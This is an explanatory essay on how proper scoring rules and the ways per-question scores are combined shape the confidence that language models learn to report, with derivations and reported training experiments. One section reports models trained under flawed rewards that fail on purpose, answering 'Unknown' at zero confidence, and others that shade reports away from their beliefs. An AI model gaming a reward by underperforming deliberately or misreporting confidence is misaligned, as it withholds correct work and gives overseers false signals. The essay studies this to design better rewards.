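# How combining per-question scores changes the confidence a model learns to report

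## Confidence reports, scoring rules and totals

A language model can attach a number from 0 to 1 to each answer as its estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Developers grade these numbers in benchmarks and, increasingly, train models on them, giving higher rewards for high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. Both practices use scoring rules, which are formulas from weather forecasting and statistics that turn one stated probability and one outcome into a score. Under the best-known rules, anyone who wants the highest expected score on a single question should state the probability they actually hold. But developers combine the scores from many questions into one number, and whether this property still holds depends on how they combine them.

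Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states a confidence with each. It is right about three times in four and cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Under one common scoring rule, if the evaluator averages the 100 scores, the best confidence to state is 0.75. If the evaluator counts the score of every wrong answer twice, the best confidence is 0.6. If the evaluator keeps only the worst of the 100 scores, it is 0.5. The model's knowledge is the same in all three cases, but with enough training it would learn to state a different confidence for each total.

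An *item* is one question, the model's answer, its stated confidence (the *report*, r) and whether the answer was right. The *belief*, p, is how often the model is right on items like this one, and a report is honest when r = p. The *aggregate* is the rule that combines many item scores into one number. Each aggregate determines a *reporting map*, the function that takes a belief to the report with the best expected result under that aggregate.

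### What a network's belief is

A human forecaster's belief is a subjective probability, but the word needs more care when applied to a network. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that once the model has written its answer, the objective probability of success is already 0 or 1. The remaining uncertainty is that of a predictor with limited information and computation. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable definition. Let h be the network's internal representation of the question, the reasoning and the answer at the moment it states a confidence. The belief is the probability that the answer is right given h, or the share of right answers among all the items that the network cannot tell apart.

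Under this definition, that share depends on both the network and the population of questions, and the network need not store it anywhere. Two networks can therefore hold different beliefs about the same questions without either being wrong. Suppose a stronger network could split the 100 questions above into 50 that it gets right 90% of the time and 50 that it gets right 60% of the time. Its honest reports are 0.9 for the first group and 0.6 for the second, while the weaker network's honest report is 0.75 for all 100.

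Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, state the theorem that makes this the right notion of belief for a trained system. When a strictly proper score is averaged over a population of cases, the unique best forecast in each case is the conditional probability of the outcome given what the forecaster can see.

### Two strictly proper scores

Let x be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score, written as a reward, is

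−(r − x)²

and the log score is ln r if the answer is right and ln(1 − r) if it is wrong. The first comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper from the U.S. Weather Bureau. By Waghmare and Ziegel's account, Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. They also note that the literature uses both signs. With the minus sign, higher is better; most published Brier scores drop it, so that lower is better.

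A model with belief p that reports r has an expected Brier score of −p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r². The derivative with respect to r is

2p(1 − r) − 2(1 − p)r = 2(p − r),

which is positive while the report is below the belief and negative once it is above. The expected score therefore has a single peak, at r = p. For the log score the expected value is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and its derivative, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), simplifies to (p − r)/(r(1 − r)). That changes sign at the same place.

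A score is *strictly proper* if only the honest confidence report maximizes its expected value, and merely proper if other reports can tie with the honest one. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is merely proper, because the reported confidence doesn't affect it. It therefore gives the model no reason to report honestly.

For a belief of 0.75 the Brier score works out as follows.

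| Report | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.75 | −0.0625 | −0.5625 | −0.1875 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 |

Full doubt (0.5) and full certainty (1) tie here, each averaging 0.0625 below the honest report of 0.75. In general the average shortfall is (r − p)², so small errors lower the score very little. Reporting 0.70 instead of 0.75 lowers it by 0.0025. The honest report averages −p(1 − p), so a network scores better if it can tell easier questions from harder ones. A network that can split its questions into a 0.9 group and a 0.6 group averages −0.165, against −0.1875 for one that cannot.

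The two scores differ most in how heavily they penalize confident errors. The penalty for a wrong answer at 0.99 confidence is about 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the log score, and at a confidence of 1 the log penalty is infinite.

The middle columns of the table matter as much as the last one because they show that reporting 0.5 gives the same score whatever happens, while the score for the honest report depends on the outcome. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) works through the same case as a payment of 100(1 − (r − x)²). An analyst with belief 0.75 can get an expected 81.25 by reporting it honestly or a certain 75 by reporting 0.5, and a sufficiently risk-averse analyst takes the 75. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* (Carvalho, 2015) notes that propriety assumes risk neutrality, meaning that only the expected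 score counts. A network has little or no risk aversion of its own, but the way its scores are combined can train it to report as if it were risk-averse.

### How the score moves with the report

All smooth proper rules share one structure, and it gives a quick way to work out the best report under many aggregates. Let S₁(r) be the score if the answer is right and S₀(r) the score if it is wrong. For every p, the slope of pS₁ + (1 − p)S₀ has to be zero at r = p. Writing that condition at each r gives r S₁′(r) = −(1 − r) S₀′(r). Dividing both sides by r(1 − r) and calling the common value w(r) gives

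S₁′(r) = w(r)(1 − r) and S₀′(r) = −w(r) r.

The weight w is positive for a strictly proper rule, except that it can be zero at isolated points. It equals 2 for the Brier score and 1/(r(1 − r)) for the log score. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) states the identity for losses and credits it to Shuford and colleagues. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a version for language models whose reward is one function of confidence when they are right and another when they are wrong.

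The identity shows that a report is a bet at particular odds. At r = 0.9 under the Brier score, raising the report by 0.01 gains about 0.002 if the answer is right and loses about 0.018 if it is wrong. The loss is nine times the gain, so the increase breaks even when the model believes its answer has a 0.9 probability of being right. Choosing a different proper rule changes w, which scales both the gain and the loss, but doesn't change their ratio. An aggregate that changes the relative weight of the two outcomes moves the break-even point and therefore the best report.

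Models often have to state whole percentages, which rules out the exact optimum. Tan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the best available report is the permitted value just above or just below the model's belief. With whole percentages and the Brier score, rounding worsens the expected score by at most 0.000025 per item, which is small enough to ignore.

### Calibration and its error

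Calibration is a property of a set of reports. A model is *calibrated* if, among the items it reports at 0.8, 80% are right, and likewise for every other value it uses. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) takes from work by Naeini and colleagues. It sorts the items into bins by reported confidence, takes the gap between the share right and the mean report in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size:

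ECE = Σ (items in bin / all items) × |share right − mean report|.

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the reports are binned. For example, a model reports 0.9 on five items and gets four right, then reports 0.3 on five others and gets two right. With a separate bin for each group, the shares right are 0.8 and 0.4, the gap is 0.1 in each bin, and the ECE is 0.1. With all ten items in a single bin, the mean report and the share right are both 0.6, so the ECE is zero, because the overconfidence in one group cancels the underconfidence in the other. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) use ten bins of equal width, a common choice, and warn that results are sensitive to it.

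If the model instead reports 0.6 on all ten items, its ECE is zero however the evaluator draws the bins, because six of the ten are right. Its average Brier score falls from −0.21 to −0.24 because the reports no longer separate the stronger group from the weaker one. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives a similar example of a classifier that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 on a set in which seven of ten pictures are cats. A low ECE also does not imply good answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error. Calibration is worth having, but a metric that measures only calibration does not reward higher confidence on the items the model is more likely to get right, and it is a questionable objective.

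### What an aggregate can do to a report

Some ways of combining scores still make it best for a model to report its actual belief. The plain average of Brier scores is one, because each report r affects only its own term, so the best report on every question is still the model's belief p.

The aggregate can also change every report while keeping all the information. Suppose the evaluator counts the scores of wrong answers twice. The best report then satisfies p(1 − r) = 2(1 − p)r by the slope identity. The weight w cancels, so the result is the same for any strictly proper rule. The odds of the report are half the odds of the belief, which gives r = p/(2 − p). A belief of 0.75 becomes a report of 0.6, and 0.9 becomes 0.82. Higher beliefs still get higher reports, and anyone who knows the aggregate can recover the belief as p = 2r/(1 + r). A reader who takes the 0.6 as the model's belief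 will underestimate that belief.

Other aggregates destroy information. If the evaluator grades the 100 questions by the single worst Brier score, reporting 0.5 everywhere guarantees −0.25. To do better, the model would need every report to be on the right side of 0.5. If it is right three times in four, independently on each question, the chance of that is about 3 in 10 trillion. Even on a question where its belief is 0.99, a higher report gains nothing, because a good score there cannot raise the minimum and a bad one can lower it. The model therefore reports 0.5 whatever its belief, and no later correction can recover the differences.

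The analysis so far assumes that the model finds and states the best report for its belief. Real training only approximates that. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show that the best predictor within a restricted family can be badly miscalibrated even under a strictly proper score. Their example is logistic regression on two overlapping groups of points, where a constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but the fitted curve scores better and is miscalibrated. They also show that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its reports, such as replacing every 0.8 with 0.6, would improve its expected score. This condition is much weaker than being the best possible predictor, and large networks can plausibly come close to meeting it.

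Models that write their confidence as text can be hard to train to report low values, because they rarely state them. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three open models on a set of mathematics problems and found that fewer than 5% of confidence reports were below 0.5, for both right and wrong answers. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the rewards of its own sampled outputs, can only reward a confidence value that the model sometimes states, and they prove that the push on each value is proportional to how often the model states it. One model they trained with a Brier-based reward lost 39.1% in accuracy between an easier and a harder mathematics benchmark, while its mean confidence fell by only 9.7%. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, also found that reports clustered on a few values after training. A reporting map is therefore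 best read as the direction in which an aggregate pushes a model's reports. How much the reports change depends on where they started and how widely the model explores other values.

### Where the combining happens

Scores get combined in three places, and a single project can use a different aggregate in each. The most visible is the published metric. ffrench-Constant and colleagues average the Brier score over 200 multiple-choice questions for 15 models. The best two score 0.103 with the minus sign dropped, compared with 0.1875 for a model that guesses among the four options and reports 25% confidence. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) compute a single calibration error over the whole set, using a variant of the ECE that squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, uses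 the same formula on 398 problems. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which tests forecasting systems, reports three aggregates for the same forecasts, each with a different reporting map: the mean Brier score, the average over the worst 10% of questions, and the ECE.

Training also combines per-question scores. Damani and colleagues give each response 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, subtract the squared error of its stated confidence (the Brier score), and train the model to maximize the average reward. They include the correctness term because the Brier score alone gives the same score to a wrong answer at confidence 0 as to a right answer at confidence 1. The correctness term does not depend on the stated confidence, so for any given answer, reporting confidence honestly still maximizes the expected reward.

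The least visible place is the arithmetic inside the training algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common method for training reasoning models, samples several responses to the same question and does not use their rewards as they stand. As Fan and colleagues write it, each response counts by

(its reward − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The divisor depends on the rewards, which depend on the reports. So the software can maximise something other than the average of a strictly proper score, even when the developer specified that average as the objective.

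## Sums and averages of proper scores

If training maximises the expected sum of strictly proper item scores, the honest report is the best report on every item. The proof is short and relies on few assumptions. Experimental results are mixed on how close trained models come to that optimum.

### Why a sum keeps reports honest

Suppose a model answers n questions. On question i its belief is pᵢ, it reports rᵢ, and the outcome xᵢ is 1 or 0. With a strictly proper score S, the total is

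T = S(r₁, x₁) + S(r₂, x₂) + … + S(rₙ, xₙ).

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

E[T] = E[S(r₁, x₁)] + E[S(r₂, x₂)] + … + E[S(rₙ, xₙ)].

Each report rᵢ affects only one term of the expected total. Because S is strictly proper, that term is highest only when rᵢ = pᵢ, so the expected total is highest when every report is honest. Under the Brier score, dishonest reports lower the expected total by Σ(rᵢ − pᵢ)².

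The outcomes do not have to be independent. Suppose two questions depend on the same fact, so that a model with a belief of 0.75 on each gets either both right or both wrong. Its honest reports score a total of −0.125 with probability 0.75 and −1.125 with probability 0.25, which averages −0.375. Independent outcomes would give the same average, twice the per-question average of −0.1875. Correlation doubles the variance of the total but does not change its expected value. Variance does matter when the evaluator applies a nonlinear function to the total.

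The proof assumes that a report affects only its own score. If the model receives some outcomes before it answers later questions, its belief on a later question is the probability given everything it has received by then, and the proof still holds. It fails if a report changes which questions come next, for example if reporting low confidence ends the test early.

An evaluator can multiply each question's score by a fixed positive weight without changing which report maximises its expected value. Counting one question five times multiplies the expected loss from misreporting on it by five, but the best report is still the model's belief. Dividing the total by n doesn't change the best report either. The evaluator could even use a different strictly proper rule on each question. But the weight must not depend on the outcome or on what the model reports. Counting wrong answers twice, for example,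 turned a belief of 0.75 into a report of 0.6. Averaging over only the attempted questions lets the model change the denominator by skipping questions, and group normalisation divides by a number that depends partly on the sampled reports.

Scores can also be averaged over a fixed number of answers within a single response. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to write K different answers to one question, with a confidence for each, and subtract the average of the K squared errors from the reward. Since K is fixed in advance, each confidence should equal the model's belief in that answer. Where only one answer can be right, they also require the confidences to sum to at most 1, which excludes no honest response because honest beliefs in mutually exclusive answers already meet that limit. On a set of medical cases with K = 3, the trained model gave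 an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per response, compared with 0.65 in three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer. However, its first answer was right less often, at 43% compared with 55%.

Gradients add in the same way as scores, which matters because training follows gradients. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a tidy case, in which the confidence is the network's own probability for an option and not a number written as text. The network picks option a with probability qₐ and receives the reward cₐ − qₐ, where cₐ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if not. The average gradient is then

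Σ (cₐ − qₐ)∇qₐ = −½ ∇ Σ (qₐ − cₐ)²,

which is half the gradient of the full Brier reward. Over a batch of questions these gradients sum to half the gradient of the total. With a plain reward of 1 or 0 the −qₐ drops out, and the average gradient only pushes the probability of the right option toward 1. *Narrow Decision Models* accordingly expects that reward to produce overconfidence.

### Items the model cannot tell apart

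The proof lets each report vary freely, but a network has to give the same report on items it cannot distinguish. Suppose it must state one number r for a group of items with frequencies pᵢ and weights wᵢ. Write S₁(r) and S₀(r) for the scores of a right and a wrong answer. The group's expected score is

Σ wᵢ[pᵢS₁(r) + (1 − pᵢ)S₀(r)] = W[p̄S₁(r) + (1 − p̄)S₀(r)],

where W is the sum of the weights and p̄ = Σwᵢpᵢ / W. This is W times the expected score of a single item with belief p̄, so the best report is p̄ under any strictly proper rule.

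With equal weights, p̄ is the pooled frequency, such as 0.75 for the earlier mix of 50 items at 0.9 and 50 at 0.6.

Unequal weights can make the best report differ from the network's accuracy. If the evaluator counts the harder 50 items three times, the best single report is (0.9 + 3 × 0.6)/4 = 0.675, although the network is right on 75% of the items. A network that can distinguish the two groups reports 0.9 and 0.6 under any positive weights. Fixed weights therefore keep reports honest only if the model can detect whatever the weights depend on. A benchmark that weights questions by how many other systems failed them would probably violate this condition.

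Training can also easily get stuck at pooling. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewards based only on final outcomes may encourage base-rate policies, in which a forecaster states roughly the overall frequency for every question.

Most networks are in between: they can separate some items but cannot match every belief exactly. The choice of proper rule matters for them because it determines how much each error lowers the expected score. By the slope identity, the expected score changes with r at the rate w(r)(p − r), so a small error lowers it by about ½w(p)(r − p)². Under the Brier score, an error of a given size has the same effect at every belief, while under the log score its effect is about five times as large at p = 0.05 as at p = 0.5.

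Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested how much difference this makes. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, changing only the scoring rule between runs, and tested it on 965 others. Two of the rules come from the beta family, which lets the designer choose which probabilities get more weight. Beta(2,8) puts more weight on low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) concentrates it around 0.5. The table shows the Brier score without its minus sign, so lower is better in both columns.

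| Training reward | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 |

All five rules have the same best report, yet the model trained with Beta(8,8) is hardly better calibrated than the untrained one. A likely reason is that this rule weights an error at 0.5 about 1,300 times as heavily as the same error at 0.1. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so many good forecasts are low, and there the rule provides almost no training signal. The differences among the other four are too small to be reliable, since the main comparison uses one training run per rule. All five models beat the base-rate policy of stating 28.5% on every question, which would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.204.

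Tan and colleagues deliberately use the same freedom to build proper rewards that penalize overstating a belief less than understating it by the same amount, and others that do the reverse. The trained models' reported confidence mostly shifted in the predicted direction.

### A point for being right

So far, the answer has been fixed and only the reported confidence could vary, but in training the model chooses both. Under the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer with a reported confidence of 0 gets a perfect score of 0, while a sincere answer that the model believes has a 0.5 chance of being correct averages −0.25 if it reports that belief.

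With the extra point that Damani and colleagues give for a right answer, the expected reward for an honest report becomes

p − p(1 − p) = p².

The expected score rises with p, so the likelier of two answers always earns more on average. A sincere attempt with a 0.5 chance of being correct now earns 0.25 on average, while a deliberate error earns nothing. Damani and colleagues prove that this score gives the model an incentive both to choose the likelier answer and to report its confidence honestly.

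The same bonus does not rescue the log score. The honest expected reward is then

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

or p minus the entropy of the belief. At p = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, whereas a deliberately wrong answer at confidence 0 earns 0. Tan and colleagues put the break-even belief at about 0.648. On any question where its belief is lower than that, the model does better by failing on purpose.

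A short calculation shows what separates the two rules. Let λ be the bonus and V(p) the expected reward for an honest report, λp + pS₁(p) + (1 − p)S₀(p). At the honest report a small change in r has no first-order effect, so

V′(p) = λ + S₁(p) − S₀(p).

For the Brier score, S₁ − S₀ = 2p − 1, which never falls below −1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the log score, the difference is ln(p/(1 − p)), which falls without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough for every value of p. Damani and colleagues therefore extend their theorem to bounded proper rules, provided the bonus is large enough for the rule.

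Tan and colleagues let the bonus vary with confidence and find the exact condition. The reward must satisfy the slope identity with a weight that is never negative, and at the lowest confidence the model can state, the reward for a right answer must be at least as large as the reward for a wrong one. Comparing the two rewards at the lowest confidence is enough because the reward for a right answer rises with confidence and the reward for a wrong one falls, so the gap between them widens.

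If a developer doubles the Brier term but keeps the bonus at 1, the reward fails the condition, because a right answer at confidence 0 earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. When the model honestly reports its belief p that its answer is right, its expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative for p between 0 and 0.5. The log score becomes safe if the developer restricts confidence to the range from 1/203 to 202/203 and multiplies the score by 1/ln 202, about 0.19. Right and wrong answers then earn the same reward at the bottom of the range.

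Tan and colleagues also prove that every reward meeting the condition is, up to added constants, a weighted combination of quizzes. A quiz with threshold t gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, so answering is better than abstaining only if the model's belief that its answer is right exceeds t. A model that reports r in effect answers every quiz with a threshold below r and abstains from the rest. The reward of Damani and colleagues gives the quiz with threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t).

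Experiments can show whether a model learns to fail on purpose during training. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed two source paragraphs at random from each question, which made some questions much harder than others. The table gives the trained models' accuracy by difficulty and the belief below which failing on purpose earns more.

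| Reward | Break-even belief | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for right, 0 for wrong | none | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Point plus Brier | none | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Point plus twice Brier | 0.5 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Point plus log | 0.648 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier alone | 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The losses closely match the theory. They grow with the break-even belief, and when the Brier term is doubled, they are proportionally largest on the hard questions, where beliefs are lowest. By the end of training, a model might answer "Unknown" and report a confidence of 0. The clipped log reward caused no such loss.

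But the incentive does not always take effect. On DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, both flawed bonus rewards drove accuracy from around 40–50% to almost zero. On the hard problems of another set, Big-Math, doubling the Brier term left accuracy at 31.9%, against 32.3% for the plain correctness reward, although most of the model's beliefs there were presumably below 0.5. One run with no loss of accuracy therefore does not show that the reward is safe.

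### What training achieves

Damani and colleagues used their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, in separate runs on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and 15,000 Big-Math problems. For comparison, they trained the same model on correctness alone, and trained a classifier to predict when that model was right. The "new" columns show averages over five or six datasets of other kinds.

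| Training data and method | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, new | ECE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness, then classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Big-Math: untrained | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Big-Math: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
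| Big-Math: correctness, then classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Big-Math: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On familiar questions, RLCR's confidence reports are close to honest, and it loses less than one point of accuracy. On new questions, its confidence is still off by 0.21 to 0.25 on average. That is about half the error of the model trained only on correctness, but large for anyone who wants to use the confidence as a probability.

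Only a little of RLCR's gain comes from its prompt, which asks the model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence. The correctness-only model's ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34 when Damani and colleagues gave it the same prompt. The RLCR model's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when they told it to skip that reasoning.

Another way to rule out deliberate failure is to leave the answer out of the optimisation. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) lets the model write its answer, then treats that answer as fixed and trains only the words that state the confidence. The log score is safe here even without a bonus, because the model can no longer replace a good answer with a bad one. The paper uses a clipped log score, with confidences from 0 to 10. After training on TriviaQA, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and its accuracy stayed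 at 63.1%.

Other models were less well calibrated after the same training. Gemma-2-9B had an ECE of 0.092, Qwen-2.5-7B of 0.130 and Qwen-2.5-3B of 0.148, all down from above 0.3. Results on new tasks also varied. The Llama model's ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions, but it barely changed, from 0.282 to 0.293, on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

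Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, dispense with reinforcement learning. Just before the model writes its confidence, it assigns a probability qᵢ to each whole percentage i. ConfTuner minimises the squared error averaged over those probabilities,

Σ qᵢ(x − i/100)²,

so it scores all 101 possible reports at once instead of one sampled report. The expression is linear in the qᵢ, so its expected value is lowest when all the probability sits on the percentage nearest the belief.

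Li and colleagues needed only 2,000 training examples and four minutes to apply the method. On HotpotQA, expected calibration error fell from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.677 to 0.103 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.631 to 0.421 for Qwen2.5-7B. Li and colleagues say that data quality, model architecture and optimisation dynamics can make results differ from theory.

The gradient of the loss suggests one more specific reason. For the network's raw score for percentage i, the gradient equals qᵢ times the difference between that percentage's squared error and the average squared error. If the model almost never considers a percentage, training therefore barely changes its raw score. Wang and colleagues found the same obstacle in reinforcement learning. Averaging over all reports removes the sampling noise, but learning still depends on where the model starts.

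*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) adds a second confidence to the RLCR reward: the model also states how sure it is of its reasoning, s. The reward falls by λ(r − s)² if the answer is right and by λs² if it is wrong, where λ can differ between the two cases. The aim is to give a right answer full reward only when the model also trusts the reasoning behind it.

The addition changes the best report. Setting the slopes of the expected reward in r and s to zero, with the same λ in both cases, gives s = pr and

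r = p / (1 + λp(1 − p)).

For λ = 0.5, a belief of 0.75 becomes a report of 0.69. RL-ARC therefore shades reports downward, and its reward is no longer proper for the answer's confidence. Lee and Lee's ablation suggests that this shading is not what improved calibration, although it could look like an improvement in an overconfident model. With only the penalty on wrong answers, the best r is p again, and the ECE on new tasks was 0.15, compared with 0.16 with both penalties and 0.20 with neither.

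Their experiments also serve as a replication of RLCR, with less favorable results than the original. In each cell, the first number is for mathematics, the training domain, and the second is for new tasks.

| Model and method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B: correctness only | 56.9% / 47.6% | 0.40 / 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: RLCR | 54.8% / 46.0% | 0.22 / 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: RL-ARC | 56.5% / 47.3% | 0.18 / 0.16 |
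| Qwen3-8B: correctness only | 66.6% / 47.2% | 0.32 / 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B: RLCR | 66.0% / 51.0% | 0.16 / 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B: RL-ARC | 66.1% / 51.6% | 0.15 / 0.17 |
| Llama-8B: correctness only | 59.5% / 40.5% | 0.35 / 0.53 |
| Llama-8B: RLCR | 52.1% / 42.1% | 0.29 / 0.28 |
| Llama-8B: RL-ARC | 56.7% / 43.3% | 0.25 / 0.19 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the error on mathematics is about twice what Damani and colleagues reported. Part of the difference probably comes from the test, because Lee and Lee added competition problems much harder than most of the training data. The loss of accuracy is harder to dismiss, particularly the seven-point drop for the Llama model.

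### Why reports still fall short

The theorem of Damani and colleagues implies that accuracy and calibration do not compete at the optimum, but Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that they compete during training. Suppose a model is overconfident overall, but its more confident responses are still right more often than its less confident ones. Training for calibration then makes the confident responses less likely, while training for accuracy makes them more likely. Ma and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the two gradients point in partly opposite directions.

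To fix this, they apply the correctness reward only to the reasoning and the calibration reward only to the words that state the confidence. On average across five mathematics benchmarks, this cut the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128 and matched the accuracy of correctness-only training, which was 4.3% above that of RLCR. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also kept the two apart and lost no accuracy, which supports the diagnosis.

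Noise is another possible cause. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a model to state the probability that a team will win an American football game, given the state of play. Rewarding the model based on the actual outcome failed. They attribute the failure to the randomness of a single outcome and to the gradient corrupting the model's written reasoning.

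Noise in the outcomes does not change the optimal report, since the proof concerns expected values, but it can make that report very hard to find. For example, if a model's belief is 0.75, reporting 0.75 instead of 0.70 improves its Brier score by 0.0025 on average. On any one item, however, the score either improves by 0.0275 or worsens by 0.0725, with a standard deviation of 0.043. It takes about 1,200 items before the average advantage is twice its standard error. If the report differs from the belief by 0.20 instead of 0.05, it takes 75 items. Training should therefore remove gross overconfidence quickly and small errors slowly.

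Singh and colleagues replaced the single outcome with the share of past games that teams won from similar positions, and kept the gradient from reaching the reasoning. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way was as well calibrated as the betting market. Ma and colleagues similarly used the share of right answers among several responses to the same question, alongside each response's own result.

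The drawback of such targets is that they pool items. As *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes, grouping states by similarity still leaves estimation noise, and a target shared by a whole group cannot teach the model to distinguish between the group's members. A model may have good reason to doubt one response to a question it usually gets right, but the group's share of right answers does not reflect that reason.

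There is also evidence that a network's activations contain better information about its chances of being right than its stated confidence does. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activations, on a forecasting model trained with reinforcement learning. The probes were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues found the same gap in some of their models even after training with a proper score. For Gemma-2-9B, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.030 for a probe and 0.092 for the stated confidence. For Qwen-2.5-3B, the figures were 0.019 and 0.148, but the probe judged a less accurate set of answers, so those two figures are not strictly comparable.

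None of this explains the larger errors on new kinds of questions, and the proof is of little help there. A network's belief is a frequency over a population of items, and training scores the reports only on the population it samples from. Two questions that look alike to the network can come from populations with very different success rates, so a report that was honest for the first can be wrong for the second. Reading the network's internal state with a probe does not solve this problem. On CommonsenseQA, the probe that Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained on trivia questions had an ECE of 0.482, worse than the 0.293 of the model's own stated confidence.

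## When the total is valued along a curve

A sum of proper scores keeps reports honest because training maximises the expected total. Suppose training instead maximises the expected value of U(T), where T is the total and U is an increasing function that is not a straight line. If U flattens as the total rises, a gain of 0.1 counts for more at a low total than at a high one. The objective is then risk-averse, because a loss lowers U by more than an equal gain raises it. If U steepens, the objective is risk-seeking.

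In *Nonlinear Utility and the Probability Score* (1970), Winkler and Murphy applied quadratic and exponential curves to a rescaled Brier score with two outcomes, according to Bickel's *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (2007). Risk-averse forecasters did best by moving their reports toward 0.5, and risk-seeking ones by pushing them toward 0 or 1. In 1971, Winkler and Murphy calculated that under one quadratic curve, a forecaster whose belief is 0.9 does best to report 0.64.

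The slope identity shows why. For a single item the objective is pU(S₁(r)) + (1 − p)U(S₀(r)). Setting its slope in r to zero, the weight w cancels and leaves

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × U′(S₁(r)) / U′(S₀(r)).

The odds of the report equal the odds of the belief times a ratio: the curve's slope at the score for a right answer divided by its slope at the score for a wrong one. Counting wrong answers twice also multiplied the odds, but always by one half, whereas this ratio depends on the report. Above 0.5, a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, so a flattening curve has a lower slope there and the odds shrink. At 0.5 the two scores are equal and the ratio is 1, so shading never moves a report to the other side of 0.5.

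Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove this for every smooth risk-averse curve and every smooth proper score that treats the two outcomes symmetrically. They also prove that a more risk-averse curve always leads to more shading.

### The exponential curve

The exponential curve U(t) = −e^(−αt), with α > 0, gives the cleanest results. Its slope is proportional to e^(−αt), so the ratio above is e^(−α(S₁ − S₀)). Writing logit p for ln(p/(1 − p)) and taking logarithms gives

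logit p = logit r + α(S₁(r) − S₀(r)).

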